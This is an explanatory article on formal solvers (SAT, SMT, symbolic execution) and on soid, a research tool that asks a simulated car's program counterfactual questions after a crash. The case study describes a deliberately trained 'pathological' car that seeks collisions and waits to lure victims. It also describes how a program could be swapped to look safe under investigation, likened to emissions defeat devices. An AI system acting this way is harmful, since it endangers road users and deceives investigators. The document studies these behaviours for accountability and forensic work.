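# Checking and explaining the decisions of autonomous systems with formal solvers

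## How a solver answers a question about a decision

A formal solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Engineers have long used solvers to check hardware and software, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2011) lists scheduling, planning and test-case generation among their other uses. More recently, researchers have applied them to autonomous systems, which choose actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, collision-avoidance controllers for aircraft, and software agents with access to a company's files. After such a system does something harmful or strange, people want to know whether it would have acted differently if the circumstances had been slightly different, and whether it could do the same thing again. If someone can write the system's decision logic as a formula, a solver can answer some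 of these questions for every input the formula covers, not just the few that someone thought to test.

Most of the difficulty lies in translating a system, a situation or a rule into a formula, which computer scientists call an encoding. Real systems are hard to encode because they contain sensors, rounding errors, learned components with very many parameters, and sometimes instructions in ordinary prose. The steps the solver then takes are much easier to follow, and a rule small enough to check by hand is enough to show nearly all of them.

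### A braking rule as a formula

Suppose that a car brakes if and only if there is an obstacle and the car is either going fast or on a wet road. Four statements describe any situation: there is an obstacle ($O$), the car is going fast ($F$), the road is wet ($W$), the car brakes ($B$). With $\land$ for "and", $\lor$ for "or", $\lnot$ for "not" and $\leftrightarrow$ for "if and only if", the rule is

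$$B \leftrightarrow (O \land (F \lor W)).$$

An assignment gives each letter the value true or false. Four letters have 16 possible assignments. Eight of them satisfy the rule, one for each combination of obstacle, speed and road, because those three values determine whether the car brakes.

To check whether the car can fail to brake when an obstacle is present, an engineer adds $O$ and $\lnot B$ to the rule and runs the solver to determine whether any assignment makes all three true. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. Here the solver returns a satisfying assignment in which $O$ is true and $F$, $W$, and $B$ are false. This means a slow car on a dry road does not brake for an obstacle, which may or may not be a defect, depending on what the designers wanted.

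SAT solvers usually work on formulas in a standard shape, an "and" of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of letters or negated letters. The braking rule turns into four clauses:

- $\lnot B \lor O$ (no braking without an obstacle)
- $\lnot B \lor F \lor W$ (no braking when slow and dry)
- $B \lor \lnot O \lor \lnot F$ (an obstacle at high speed means braking)
- $B \lor \lnot O \lor \lnot W$ (an obstacle on a wet road means braking)

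Once $O$ is true and $B$ is false, the clause about high speed can hold only if $F$ is false, and the clause about wet roads only if $W$ is false. So the solver reaches its answer without guessing. On larger formulas, the forced values run out, and the solver has to guess a value and follow the consequences. If a clause becomes false, the solver identifies which guesses caused the conflict, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks. This method, called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), is standard in practical SAT solvers. Unlike trial and error, it can use one failure to rule out a huge number of assignments, including ones the search has not reached.

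### Proving a property by refuting its negation

Safety claims are usually about what a system always does, for example that a car always brakes for an obstacle on a wet road. To prove this claim, an engineer must show that the formula "if the rule holds, and there is an obstacle, and the road is wet, then the car brakes" is valid, meaning true under every assignment. A solver only searches for one assignment that makes a formula true, so the engineer has it search for a violation by giving it the rule together with $O$, $W$ and $\lnot B$. These three facts make the rule's clause about wet roads false, so the combined formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that no violation exists and the property holds.

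If the solver had found an assignment, the engineer would have a counterexample, a concrete input on which the claimed property fails. The slow car on the dry road is a counterexample to the stronger claim that the car brakes for every obstacle.

When the constraints are unsatisfiable, the solver has no situation to show, but it can return an unsatisfiable core. *SMT Solvers*, a set of lecture slides by Frade, defines this as a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory, and calls it minimal if no smaller part of it is contradictory. Suppose a log records an obstacle, a slow car and a wet road, and a witness insists that the car did not brake. Together with the rule, this gives five constraints that cannot all hold: the rule, $O$, $\lnot F$, $W$ and $\lnot B$. The core consists of the rule, $O$, $W$ and $\lnot B$, and dropping any of these four removes the contradiction. The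 car's low speed is not in the core because the contradiction does not depend on it. Read as an explanation, the core means that, given the rule, the obstacle and the wet road were enough to make the car brake.

A the same contradiction may have several minimal cores, so an accident report that gives only one can mislead. If the car was fast *and* the road was wet, one core contains the speed and another contains the wet road, and a reader who sees only the first could wrongly conclude that the rain was irrelevant. The detail of a core also depends on how the engineer labelled the assertions. The slides *Programming Z3*, on Microsoft's widely used solver, explain that a user can label an assertion and that cores contain only labelled items. An engineer who labels the whole braking rule as one item learns only that the rule is involved in the contradiction, while one who labels each of its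 four clauses learns that the clause about wet roads is involved. Solvers also may not return a minimal core unless the user requests one, because shrinking a core takes further work.

### Numbers, and how an SMT solver handles them

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver accepts formulas that combine true-or-false variables with statements about integers, real numbers, arrays or strings of bits. The engineer can therefore replace $F$, "going fast", with $v > 50$, where $v$ is the speed in kilometres per hour. A theory fixes how the symbols are interpreted, and the choice of theory can change whether a formula is valid. For example, $x + 1 > x$ is valid over the integers, but it fails in a computer that stores $x$ as an unsigned 8-bit number, because 255 plus 1 wraps round to 0. A proof about a controller's arithmetic that assumes ideal integers can therefore miss a bug in the controller.

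Early solvers handled numbers by translating them into Boolean logic, with 32 Boolean variables for a 32-bit integer and logic gates for addition. This works, but it spreads facts as simple as $x + y = y + x$ across thousands of clauses, and the solver has to rederive them. Barrett and Tinelli's handbook chapter *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2018), which has the same title as de Moura and Bjørner's article, concentrates on the alternative, which they call the lazy approach. It combines a SAT solver with one or more theory solvers, each of which only has to check whether a list of statements in its own theory can all be true at once.

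The braking rule is enough to show how the two parts alternate. The question is whether the car can fail to brake for an obstacle when it is travelling at more than 60 km/h on a dry road. Here $p$ stands for $v > 50$ and $q$ for $v > 60$.

1. The SAT solver works on letters alone: $B \leftrightarrow (O \land (p \lor W))$, with $O$, $\lnot W$, $\lnot B$ and $q$. It finds an assignment, in which $p$ is false and $q$ is true.
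2. The theory solver translates the letters back into arithmetic and gets $v \le 50$ and $v > 60$. No number fits. It returns this pair as the reason, a small unsatisfiable core.
3. The reason becomes a new clause, $p \lor \lnot q$: a car doing more than 60 is doing more than 50.
4. The SAT solver tries again. Now $q$ forces $p$ to be true, while the rule, with an obstacle and no braking, forces $p$ to be false. No assignment remains.

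The car will always brake in that situation. If the question had been about speeds above 45, the theory solver would have received $v \le 50$ and $v > 45$ and found a value such as 48. The loop would then have stopped with a satisfying assignment that includes that speed. Frade's slides present this loop in its simplest form; production solvers also run the theory solver on partial assignments to find contradictions sooner.

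Addition and comparison of integers are decidable, which means that some procedure always ends with the right answer. No such procedure exists for formulas that also allow unrestricted multiplication of integers, or for formulas with sines and exponentials over the real numbers. Engineers soon need functions like these to describe the motion of an aircraft. On such formulas a solver may return "unknown", which is neither a proof nor a counterexample.

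### From a program to path conditions

Cars run programs, and somebody has to get from the program to the formula. Symbolic execution does this by running the program on unknowns in place of concrete inputs and collecting the condition under which each path through the code is taken. Here is one way a programmer might have written the braking rule:

```
limit = 50
if wet:
    limit = 0
if obstacle and speed > limit:
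    brake()
```

At the first branch, the symbolic executor follows both possibilities. On the wet path, it records the condition $W$ and sets `limit` to 0. On the dry path, it records $\lnot W$ and keeps `limit` at 50. At the next branch, it splits each path again.

| Path | Condition on the inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road, test passes | $W \land O \land v > 0$ | brakes |
| Wet road, test fails | $W \land \lnot(O \land v > 0)$ | does not brake |
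| Dry road, test passes | $\lnot W \land O \land v > 50$ | brakes |
| Dry road, test fails | $\lnot W \land \lnot(O \land v > 50)$ | does not brake |

These are the path conditions. Joining the two braking rows with "or" gives a formula for when the program brakes, and the engineer can ask the solver for an input on which the program and the original rule disagree. They disagree when there is an obstacle, the road is wet and the speed is not above zero. The solver may well return $v = -7$, because nothing in the formula rules out negative speeds. If the engineer adds $v \ge 0$, the solver returns $v = 0$. The rule requires a stationary car facing an obstacle on a wet road to brake, but the program does not brake. Perhaps the rule is wrong here and the program is fine. If the engineer also excludes stationary cars, the query becomes unsatisfiable, which means the program and the rule agree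 for every moving car.

Much of the work in a real case resembles that exchange. An absurd answer reveals a missing assumption, then a sensible but unexpected answer reveals a rule that nobody had thought through. The other difficulty is the number of possible paths. Thirty independent branches give more than a billion, and a loop can give an unlimited number. Engineers often limit how many times each loop can repeat, but the proof then covers only runs within that limit.

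### Before deployment and after an event

The same formula can be used for two kinds of inquiry. In a check before deployment, the engineer leaves the inputs free within some range and tries to prove that a property holds for all of them. This requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do, but it doesn't require an incident to have happened. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a recent large-scale example. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its language model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries were already in use, but the work follows the same logic as a check before deployment because the proofs start from a property rather than an accident. The project used Rocq,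 a proof assistant, which checks a proof that a person or an AI has written, whereas a solver searches for the answer itself.

After an event, the log supplies the inputs. Suppose it records an obstacle, a dry road, a speed of 45 km/h and no braking. The investigator first confirms that the formula reproduces this decision, then changes some of the facts. This is a counterfactual query, a question about what the system would or might have done if its inputs had been different. If the road had been wet, the car would have braked, because the rule allows no other outcome. If the car had been going faster, it *might* have braked, because it brakes at 55 km/h, and the solver shows this with one satisfying assignment. To show that a faster car *would* have braked, the solver must search for a faster car that does not brake and find none. That claim is false, because the car does not brake at 48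 km/h. People blur the two words in ordinary speech, but the investigator must choose between them when writing the formula. The tool in the simulated car crash, soid, was built around such queries.

A check before deployment can miss problems because it covers only the properties someone thought to state. An investigation can start from the event itself, but it needs a complete log and the exact version of the program that ran that day.

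### True of the formula, true of the system

A solver's answer applies only to the formula. In the braking rule, $W$ is supposed to mean that the road is wet, but in a car it would mean that a sensor has set a flag. If the road were wet and the sensor had not set the flag, the car would not brake for an obstacle, even though the proof that it always does so on a wet road would still be valid.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in response to a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had a language model restate a software kit in formal languages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but object that finding bugs does not establish that the code is correct. They argue that a checked proof covers only its own description of the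 code and its own specification, and that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing those two things well. They write for Runtime Verification, a firm that sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument holds regardless. Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the field, likewise observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

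A satisfiable answer is easier to check against the real system than an unsatisfiable one. If the solver returns values for which the car fails to brake, an engineer can run the real system on those values. If the car does brake, the encoding is wrong. An unsatisfiable answer means that no such values exist in the encoding, and even a thousand test runs without a failure would not confirm that the real car always brakes. Some solvers can output a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. This removes most of the doubt about the solver, but it doesn't show that the encoding is correct.

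### How hard the question is

Trying every assignment is practical for four letters, but each additional letter doubles the number of assignments. With 300 letters there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. SAT is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly and that a fast method for finding solutions would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the work grows as some fixed power of the size of the input. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly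 faster than trying all the groups. A fast method for this problem, SAT or any of tens of thousands of others would give a fast method for all of them. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026. SMT is at least as hard as SAT, since every Boolean formula is also an SMT formula. Neural networks have a separate hardness result, as the aircraft case will show.

Theorists measure progress on a restricted version called 3-SAT, in which no clause has more than three letters. (The clauses of the braking rule already meet this limit.) In 1985, Monien and Speckenmeyer published an algorithm whose running time grows as $1.618^n$ for $n$ letters, against $2^n$ for exhaustive search (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). By August 2026 the record was about $1.307^n$, according to the open-problem entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 letters,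 exhaustive search takes about $10^{30}$ steps and the record algorithm about $4 \times 10^{11}$, but the running time of all these methods still grows exponentially.

Many theorists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It holds that there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time, so researchers could lower the constant in the exponent only to some floor above zero. In October 2026, AI models at two companies refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation a day before Anthropic posted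 the paper. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

Fortnow sets out what follows in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

on a formula with $n$ letters and $m$ clauses, and it works for any fixed clause length. A stronger version of the hypothesis, about longer clauses, falls too. Many theorems had the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem is hard", and those theorems no longer give any reason to think the other problem hard, though it may be. P versus NP is untouched, because the new running time is still far above polynomial. And the gain does not spread to every NP problem. For the travelling salesman problem, Fortnow points out, the translation into 3-SAT creates so many extra letters that the old methods remain the best. Anyone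 who encodes a real controller should expect something similar, since what counts is the number of letters in the encoding, which can be vastly larger than the number of inputs to the controller.

No one has yet shown that the result changes anything for working solvers, and the formula above suggests why. If we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and take logarithms to base 2, the fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ equals 1 at $n = 65{,}536$, which is no better than trying everything, and falls to one half only at $n = 2^{256}$. The real constants are far worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out when its algorithm stops being a plain exhaustive search. For the better of two versions, this happens at $2^{131071}$ letters and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any formula that fits into a computer's memory,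 the algorithm tries every assignment. Szeider's calculation concerns only OpenAI's algorithm, and someone may yet find a practical algorithm based on it. But Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm "will never beat" CDCL.

Solvers can often solve formulas far too large for exhaustive search, because formulas that come from programs and circuits have structure that clause learning exploits. Sometimes, though, a solver runs until the engineer gives up. Theory is little help in predicting which formulas a solver can handle, so in practice an engineer writes the encoding and runs the solver with a time limit.

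## A simulated car crash: asking a driving program what it would have done

A blue car stands at the entrance to an intersection in a driving simulator. A red car approaches from the left with its right turn signal on. The blue car does not have the right of way, but it enters the intersection anyway. The red car goes straight instead of turning, and the blue car hits it in the side. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) uses this crash to try out soid, a tool that turns a driving program into a formula so that an investigator can ask what the program would have done in other circumstances.

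The blue car is plainly at fault. The team, computer scientists from Yale and Graz together with a Yale law professor, wanted to know how serious the fault was, and that depends on why the car moved. Three very different drivers could have left the same log:

- A *standard* driver saw the turn signal, took the way to be clear and went, as many people would.
- An *impatient* driver would have gone whatever the red car was doing.
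- A *pathological* driver looks for chances to cause a collision without flagrantly breaking traffic law, perhaps to stage an insurance claim.

Judson and colleagues point out that the standard and the pathological driver could both come with the same verbal explanation, that going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Such an explanation would not tell these two drivers apart, so the researchers ask about situations that never happened. Could a different turn signal have led the blue car to stay where it was? And if the blue car had arrived first, and the red car had not been signalling a turn, would the blue car have waited, for instance to lure the red car into its path? They expect "yes" and then "no" for the standard driver, "no" to both for the impatient one, and "no" and then "yes" for the pathological one.

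### Why the reason for an act matters

The legal argument starts from US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Criminal and civil law weigh intention differently, but where they punish accidental harm, they almost always punish the same harm done on purpose, and usually as heavily as they can. The victim of a staged crash has a worse grievance than the victim of a misread turn signal, even if their injuries are the same.

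None of this requires the car to have a mind. Judson and colleagues think that current systems have no goals of their own, and call them "fancy toasters". They take a functionalist view, in which an observer may attribute a purpose to conduct that fits it. They argue that courts already do something like this with people, because nobody can replay a defendant's thoughts. The court establishes what the person did and asks whether a purpose to harm fits the facts. If an investigator can do the same for a program, responsibility falls on its controller, the person or company that answers for it. They leave some hard cases open, such as that of a company whose documents show that it wanted a careful car but whose software, through a fault, behaves like a malicious one.

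Inferring purpose from conduct is less reliable for a program than for a person. Jurors know roughly how people work, and someone who waits for a car and then pulls out in front of it seldom does so for no reason. A trained program might do the same because its training never properly covered that situation, and calling that a purpose would be misleading.

Engineers cannot avoid the inquiry by proving beforehand that the car never behaves badly. They would need a specification, and nobody has one for much of what the law demands. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a talk abstract on Microsoft's website, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that laws are often ambiguous because a precise version would be politically and practically infeasible. People act on their best guess of what the law allows and settle disputes afterwards. soid is meant for that later stage, so it does not need a definition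 of good driving.

### The investigation loop

An investigation starts from the log of the blue car's program and goes round the following loop.

1. The investigator picks a critical moment in the log, here the one at which the car releases its brakes and enters the intersection.
2. They describe a scenario, which is either the logged facts or a changed version of them.
3. They name a behaviour, such as moving, and choose whether to ask if the program *did* it, *would* have done it or *might* have done it.
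4. soid runs the program symbolically within that scenario, joins the path conditions into one formula and gives the resulting question to the SMT solver Z3.
5. The answer goes into a growing list of established facts, together with a satisfying assignment if Z3 found one. The investigator then asks something else or stops.

The investigator can choose each question based on the answers so far. Judson and colleagues want to "put the agent on the stand, not just send it a questionnaire". If an answer shows that a different signal could have kept the blue car in place, the investigator can skip the question about luring, because only the standard driver was expected to react to the signal.

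The loop is adapted from an automated method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which software checks a property on a simplified version of a program. Whenever the software finds a violation that the real program could not produce, it makes the simplified version more exact and tries again. This method can run unattended because someone specifies the property at the start. A crash investigator has no such property to check, so a person must choose the questions and interpret the answers.

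Judson and colleagues built a graphical interface so that the investigator does not have to write formulas. The investigator moves a slider to the critical moment, uses menus to change a car's position or signal, and asks whether the blue car would or might have moved. They offer the interface as a tool for lawyers and regulators without technical training. As evidence, they present the interface and its response times, but they do not report any trials with lawyers.

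### The crash as a formula

soid sorts the program's variables into three groups. Environment variables hold what comes in from outside, such as the red car's position and signal. State variables hold what the program carries over from earlier steps. Decision variables hold what the program works out, including whether to move. The program can read the environment variables but cannot change them, and soid keeps them fixed from the critical moment until the program has reached its decision.

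Because of this restriction, soid needs no description of physics or of other drivers, and the analysis does not use the simulator that produced the crash. The restriction also limits what an investigator can learn. soid can establish that the blue car would have stayed put if the red car had not signalled, but not whether the cars would still have collided if the blue car had set off a second later, because that depends on what the red car would have done in the meantime.

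The past stays as it was up to the critical moment, when the investigator may change the facts without explaining how the change could have come about. This is convenient, but it can lead to a mistake. Suppose a program stores the signals it detected over the last second. If the investigator switches off the red car's signal but forgets to change the stored values, the signal vanishes in an instant, and the program may respond differently than it would to a car that never signalled. The investigator can avoid this by changing the stored values too, but only if they know those values exist.

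The logged facts become a list of equalities. Let $x$ be the red car's position along one axis and $s$ its signal. The crash is then

$$F \equiv (x = 1.376) \land (s = \text{right}) \land \dots$$

with one equality for every input. To ask about a single alternative, the investigator replaces a value, for example 1.376 with 1.250. To ask about a whole family of alternatives, they loosen a constraint:

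$$\varphi \equiv (1.0 \le x \le 1.5) \land (s = \text{right}) \land \dots$$

The loosened scenario still contains the actual crash, so soid excludes it by working with $\varphi \land \lnot F$. Otherwise, the answer to "might the car have moved?" would always be yes, since the car did move. In the 2023 paper, each constraint may involve only one variable, so an investigator cannot require, for example, that one car be further from the junction than the other. Judson and colleagues chose this limit to keep the questions simple, and their proofs do not depend on it.

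### "Would" and "might"

Two more formulas complete the query. The first, $\Pi$, describes the program by joining the path conditions with "or", each paired with the values the decision variables have at the end of that path. The second, $\beta$, describes the behaviour in question, for example that the car moves.

The program *would* have behaved that way throughout the family if

$$(\varphi \land \lnot F \land \Pi) \to \beta$$

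is valid. It *might* have behaved that way if

$$\varphi \land \lnot F \land \Pi \land \beta$$

is satisfiable. (The paper has a longer formula for "might", but it reduces to this one.)

In a toy version of the crash, only the red car's signal matters. It can be left, right or none, and the standard driver moves exactly when it is right. The signal was right in the actual case, so the family of alternative cases contains left and none. To test whether the car would have moved in both, the solver searches for a counterexample. It finds that the car stays still with the signal off, which shows the investigator why the answer is no. For an impatient driver, $\Pi$ makes the car move whatever the signal, so the solver finds no counterexample and the answer is yes.

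If the investigator had asked whether the car might have stayed put, instead of whether it would always have moved, the solver would have run the same search, because the two questions always have opposite answers.

The distinction between the two words comes from philosophy. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, David Lewis wrote $x \mathbin{\square\!\!\rightarrow} y$ for "if $x$ had happened, $y$ would have happened". Roughly, he counted such a statement as true if $y$ holds in the situations where $x$ is true but which otherwise differ least from what really happened. Judson and colleagues keep his symbol but drop the similarity comparison. They considered limiting how far a scenario may depart from the facts, but decided that a distance measure suitable for traffic and people would be too hard to define. Instead, they trust the investigator to choose sensible scenarios.

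In soid, a "would" statement is true only if it holds for every member of the family, however far that member is from what really happened. On Lewis's account, "if the red car had been further back, the blue car would have waited" can be true because the blue car waits when the red car is at any of the further-back positions closest to its real one. In soid, the same sentence is false if the blue car moves for even one position in the chosen range. Widening a family can change the answer to a "would" question from yes to no, and to a "might" question from no to yes, but never the reverse. Anyone reading a soid result therefore needs to see the family as well as the answer.

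The pseudocode in the 2023 paper contains a slip here. In it, soid negates the "would" formula and then checks the *negation* for validity. Followed literally, this would give the answer "no" to almost every question, because the negation is valid only if every possible assignment lies in the scenario and violates the behaviour. The shorter, peer-reviewed version that Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2024) published under the same title has the same line. The theorems in both versions correctly use the validity of the formula itself. The tool evidently checks the formula itself too, since it returned "yes" to several "would" questions in the experiment.

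### When a "would" answer is empty

A formula of the form "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. If no execution of the program fits the scenario, the left side of the "would" formula is false under every assignment, so the formula is valid regardless of the right side. The solver then confirms that the car would always have moved and, in a separate query, that it would always have stayed put.

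This can happen by accident. If an investigator loosens no constraint, the family starts with only the actual case, and excluding that case leaves it empty. It is also empty if the investigator requires the red car to be both inside the intersection and ten metres away from it. The rule has precedent in Lewis's theory, which also counts a "would" statement as true if its condition is impossible, but a jury that heard only "the car would have moved in every such case" would be badly misled.

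The safeguard is to first run the solver on $\varphi \land \lnot F \land \Pi$ alone. If it finds a satisfying assignment, at least one execution fits. Another way to check is to ask whether the program might have moved and whether it might have stayed. If both answers are no, the family is empty. The "would" answers in the crash experiment pass this test. For each family, the solver found a case in which the standard car stays put, so the scenario is possible, and the other cars run the same code with a different learned component.

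A missed execution path can also make an answer empty or half-empty, and this is harder to notice. The theorems assume that $\Pi$ represents the program's possible executions exactly, up to a maximum number of steps that the investigator considers reasonable. If the symbolic executor missed a path, the formula would omit the cases on that path, and a "would" claim could hold only because the solver never checked them.

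### From C code to path conditions

The blue car's program is written in C. To run it on unknowns, soid uses KLEE-Float, a version of the symbolic execution engine KLEE that supports floating-point numbers. Computers use this format for decimals such as 1.376, storing each number in a fixed number of bits and rounding after each operation. Learned components depend heavily on floating-point numbers. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 plus 0.2 is not exactly 0.3, so an encoding with ideal real numbers could place a car on the wrong side of a threshold.

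The formulas use a theory of floating-point numbers and bit strings without quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). The "for all" in a "would" question comes from the validity check. The formulas are decidable because every variable has a fixed number of bits and therefore finitely many possible values, but a program with many multiplications can still produce very large formulas.

The scenario keeps the formula small because, at each branch in the code, KLEE-Float checks which sides are possible given the scenario and the path so far, and drops the rest. Judson and colleagues illustrate this with a short function, not part of the simulated cars, that limits braking and acceleration in dangerous situations. Which of its four exits the function takes depends on whether the situation is dangerous, whether the car is in front or behind, and whether its response time has run out. If every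 input comes from a log, only one exit is reachable. If the investigator leaves open which car is in front, a second may become reachable, and if the timing is left open as well, all four may.

KLEE-Float replaces arrays with separate strings of bits and renames the variables, so soid has to add equations that link the new names to those in the investigator's question. If one of these equations were missing, the investigator's constraint on the red car's position would have no effect on the program, and the solver would answer a different question without warning.

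*soid* (2024), a separate paper about the tool by Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, lists further engines and languages that the tool can work with. One sentence in the paper mistakenly swaps the two main components, describing Z3 as the symbolic execution engine and KLEE as the solver. The mistake is understandable, since KLEE-Float calls Z3 at every branch.

Because soid works from the program's code, not just its learned component, it also covers how the program processes inputs before they reach that component. A health-risk program that misread its units went wrong at this stage.

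### Three trained drivers

The team trained three versions of the blue car in Gym-Duckietown, a driving simulator with a simple intersection. All three use the same C code but differ in a component trained by Q-learning. In Q-learning, a program estimates through trial and error how much reward each action will bring in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

The cars drove differently because the team trained them with different rewards. Training rewarded the standard car for speed and penalised it heavily for crashing, but did not penalise it for safely moving without the right of way. The impatient car got 2,000 points for finishing its route and lost nothing for a collision. The pathological car got 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing. It also got 10 points for standing still at the entrance to an empty intersection while other cars were waiting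 to enter, and lost 10 for moving there, which encouraged it to wait for a car to hit. Because the team set these rewards, the experiment has a known right answer for each car, which real investigations lack.

The solver then answered four kinds of question. The times below are averages of ten runs on a workstation with 64 GB of memory.

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Total time | Paths |
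|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move, given the logged facts? | yes | yes | yes | about 4 s | 1 |
| Might it have stayed put if the red car's signal had been different? | yes | no | no | about 8 s | 3 |
| Might it have stayed put with any signal and the red car anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5? | yes | no | yes | 138 to 280 s | 19 |
| Might it have stayed put with a different signal and a third car nearby? | yes | no | no | about 16 s | 3 |

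The first row shows that the program chose to move, which rules out a brake failure. The question about the signal separates the standard car from the other two, which would have moved whatever the signal. The question about position separates those two. No combination of signal and position in the range keeps the impatient car in place, but at least one does so for the pathological car. That combination must involve a different position for the red car, because the row above covers the other signals at the original position.

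The query behind the position row was broader than the team's second question, so the standard car's "yes" does not refute the team's prediction of "no". The question was about a blue car that arrives first and faces a red car with no turn signal. The query allowed any signal and a range of positions, so it included all the cases from the signal question. The standard car stays put in some of those cases, so the "yes" was certain before the solver started. To test the prediction, an investigator would have to keep the red car's turn signal off and choose positions that actually let the blue car arrive first.

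The pathological car's "yes" shows only that the car stays put in at least one situation in the family, not that it is waiting for a victim. Q-learning gives poor estimates for situations that seldom came up in training, so the action chosen there may be close to arbitrary, and a solver that searches every value in a range is very good at finding such situations. We know from the reward code that the pathological car had a reason to wait. An investigator without that code should follow up with a narrower "would" question, such as whether the car waits in *every* case in which the intersection is empty and another car is about to enter. A consistent pattern of waiting would be much harder to attribute to patchy training.

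The team also chose the three labels in advance, so a real car might fit none of them, or might behave like the standard driver at one junction and the impatient one at the next. In the tool paper, Judson and colleagues call the impatient driver "reckless", although the table of results keeps the old name. They caution against treating its behaviour as wrong in itself, since an emergency could make a minor crash the lesser harm. They also add two more drivers, a hand-written "ideal" car and a trained "defensive" one, and report that the defensive car does not crash in this situation.

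### Sharing blame between machines

The approach extends to accidents that involve several automated systems. Judson and colleagues sketch one in which a pedestrian walks against the signal while a turning truck blocks the car's view of them. An automated system that manages the intersection mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. A moment later the car's own sensors identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late to avoid a collision.

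Their questions concern two moments. At the time of the warning, did the message lead the car to brake, and would a correct message have led it to brake harder? When the sensors picked up the pedestrian, did the car brake harder, and would it have braked less sharply if the sensors had made the same mistake as the intersection? The answers yes, yes, yes and no would suggest that the intersection system was at fault, because the car acted as if it had a faster-moving cyclist to avoid. The answers no, no, yes and no would suggest that the car was at fault, because the warning made little difference to it. Only the first two answers differ, so an investigator who looked only at the instant before impact could not tell the two cases apart.

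### What a question costs

Of the 21 queries in the full results, 15 took less than 20 seconds, quick enough for an investigator to ask one question after another in a single sitting. The solver is more useful for the other six, which ask about a range of positions. An engineer could answer the signal question by running the program twice, because it has only two cases besides the real one. Between 1.0 and 1.5, a 32-bit floating-point number can take about four million values, and a 64-bit one more than two quadrillion. Nobody could try every 64-bit value, but the solver covers them all in a few minutes.

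This single range raised the number of paths from 3 to 19 and the total time by a factor of 18 to 36, depending on the car. Symbolic execution took most of the extra time. Judson and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown may be a significant limitation in practice, since people naturally ask about ranges of this kind in machine-learning systems. A second or third range could multiply the paths again. A car on a real road also has far more inputs than one in a simulator with a single junction.

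Adding irrelevant detail increased the total time less. When the team added a third car outside the intersection, the number of paths stayed at 3 and the time roughly doubled, because the formulas got longer but not more complicated.

Judson and colleagues found that "would" and "might" questions took nearly identical time for all the families, and concluded that small questions asked after an event avoid the combinatorial explosion that hampers verification in advance. The times agree to within a tenth of a second for the signal questions, but not for the position range, where the pathological car took 166 seconds for "would" and 280 for "might", and the impatient car took 220 and 139. Nearly all of the difference arose during symbolic execution, which receives the same scenario in either case, so it probably reflects variation between runs. Even equal times would be weak evidence for the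 conclusion, because the team compared "would it always move?" with "might it have stayed?", which require the same search by the solver. The low path counts are better evidence that narrow questions keep the work manageable.

### Can the car lie?

Judson and colleagues write that a formal method can be a better witness than a person in one sense, because "while the human can lie, the car cannot". This is true of the step from the formula to the answer, but not of the material from which soid builds the formula. The team is open about the assumptions involved.

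soid takes the log to be authentic and the program to be the one that ran in the car. In most cases both will come from the controller, who may be the defendant. The first question in the table, whether the program reproduces the logged decision, gives some protection, because a careless substitution would fail it. But a company could supply a program that agrees with the real one on the day of the crash and drives like a saint in every other situation. soid would then prove, correctly, that the wrong program would have behaved well. Judson and colleagues mention the "defeat devices" that some car makers used to cheat emissions tests, and suggest two remedies. One is a logging system that makes tampering detectable. The other is verifiable computation, in which cryptography establishes that a particular program produced a particular output.

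The log also records the world as the car perceived it, so soid cannot reveal a broken sensor, as with the wet-road flag in the braking rule.

The program must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same decision. If a program draws random numbers, "would it have waited?" may have only a probability as its answer, not a yes or no. The investigation of a pedestrian struck in simulation uses probabilities to measure intent instead. The method also could not handle deep neural networks, which many modern driving systems depend on. Both the 2023 paper and the tool paper leave these networks to future work, which would likely use solvers designed for them. The experiment therefore covers learned behaviour, but not of the kind or size that an investigator would most often meet.

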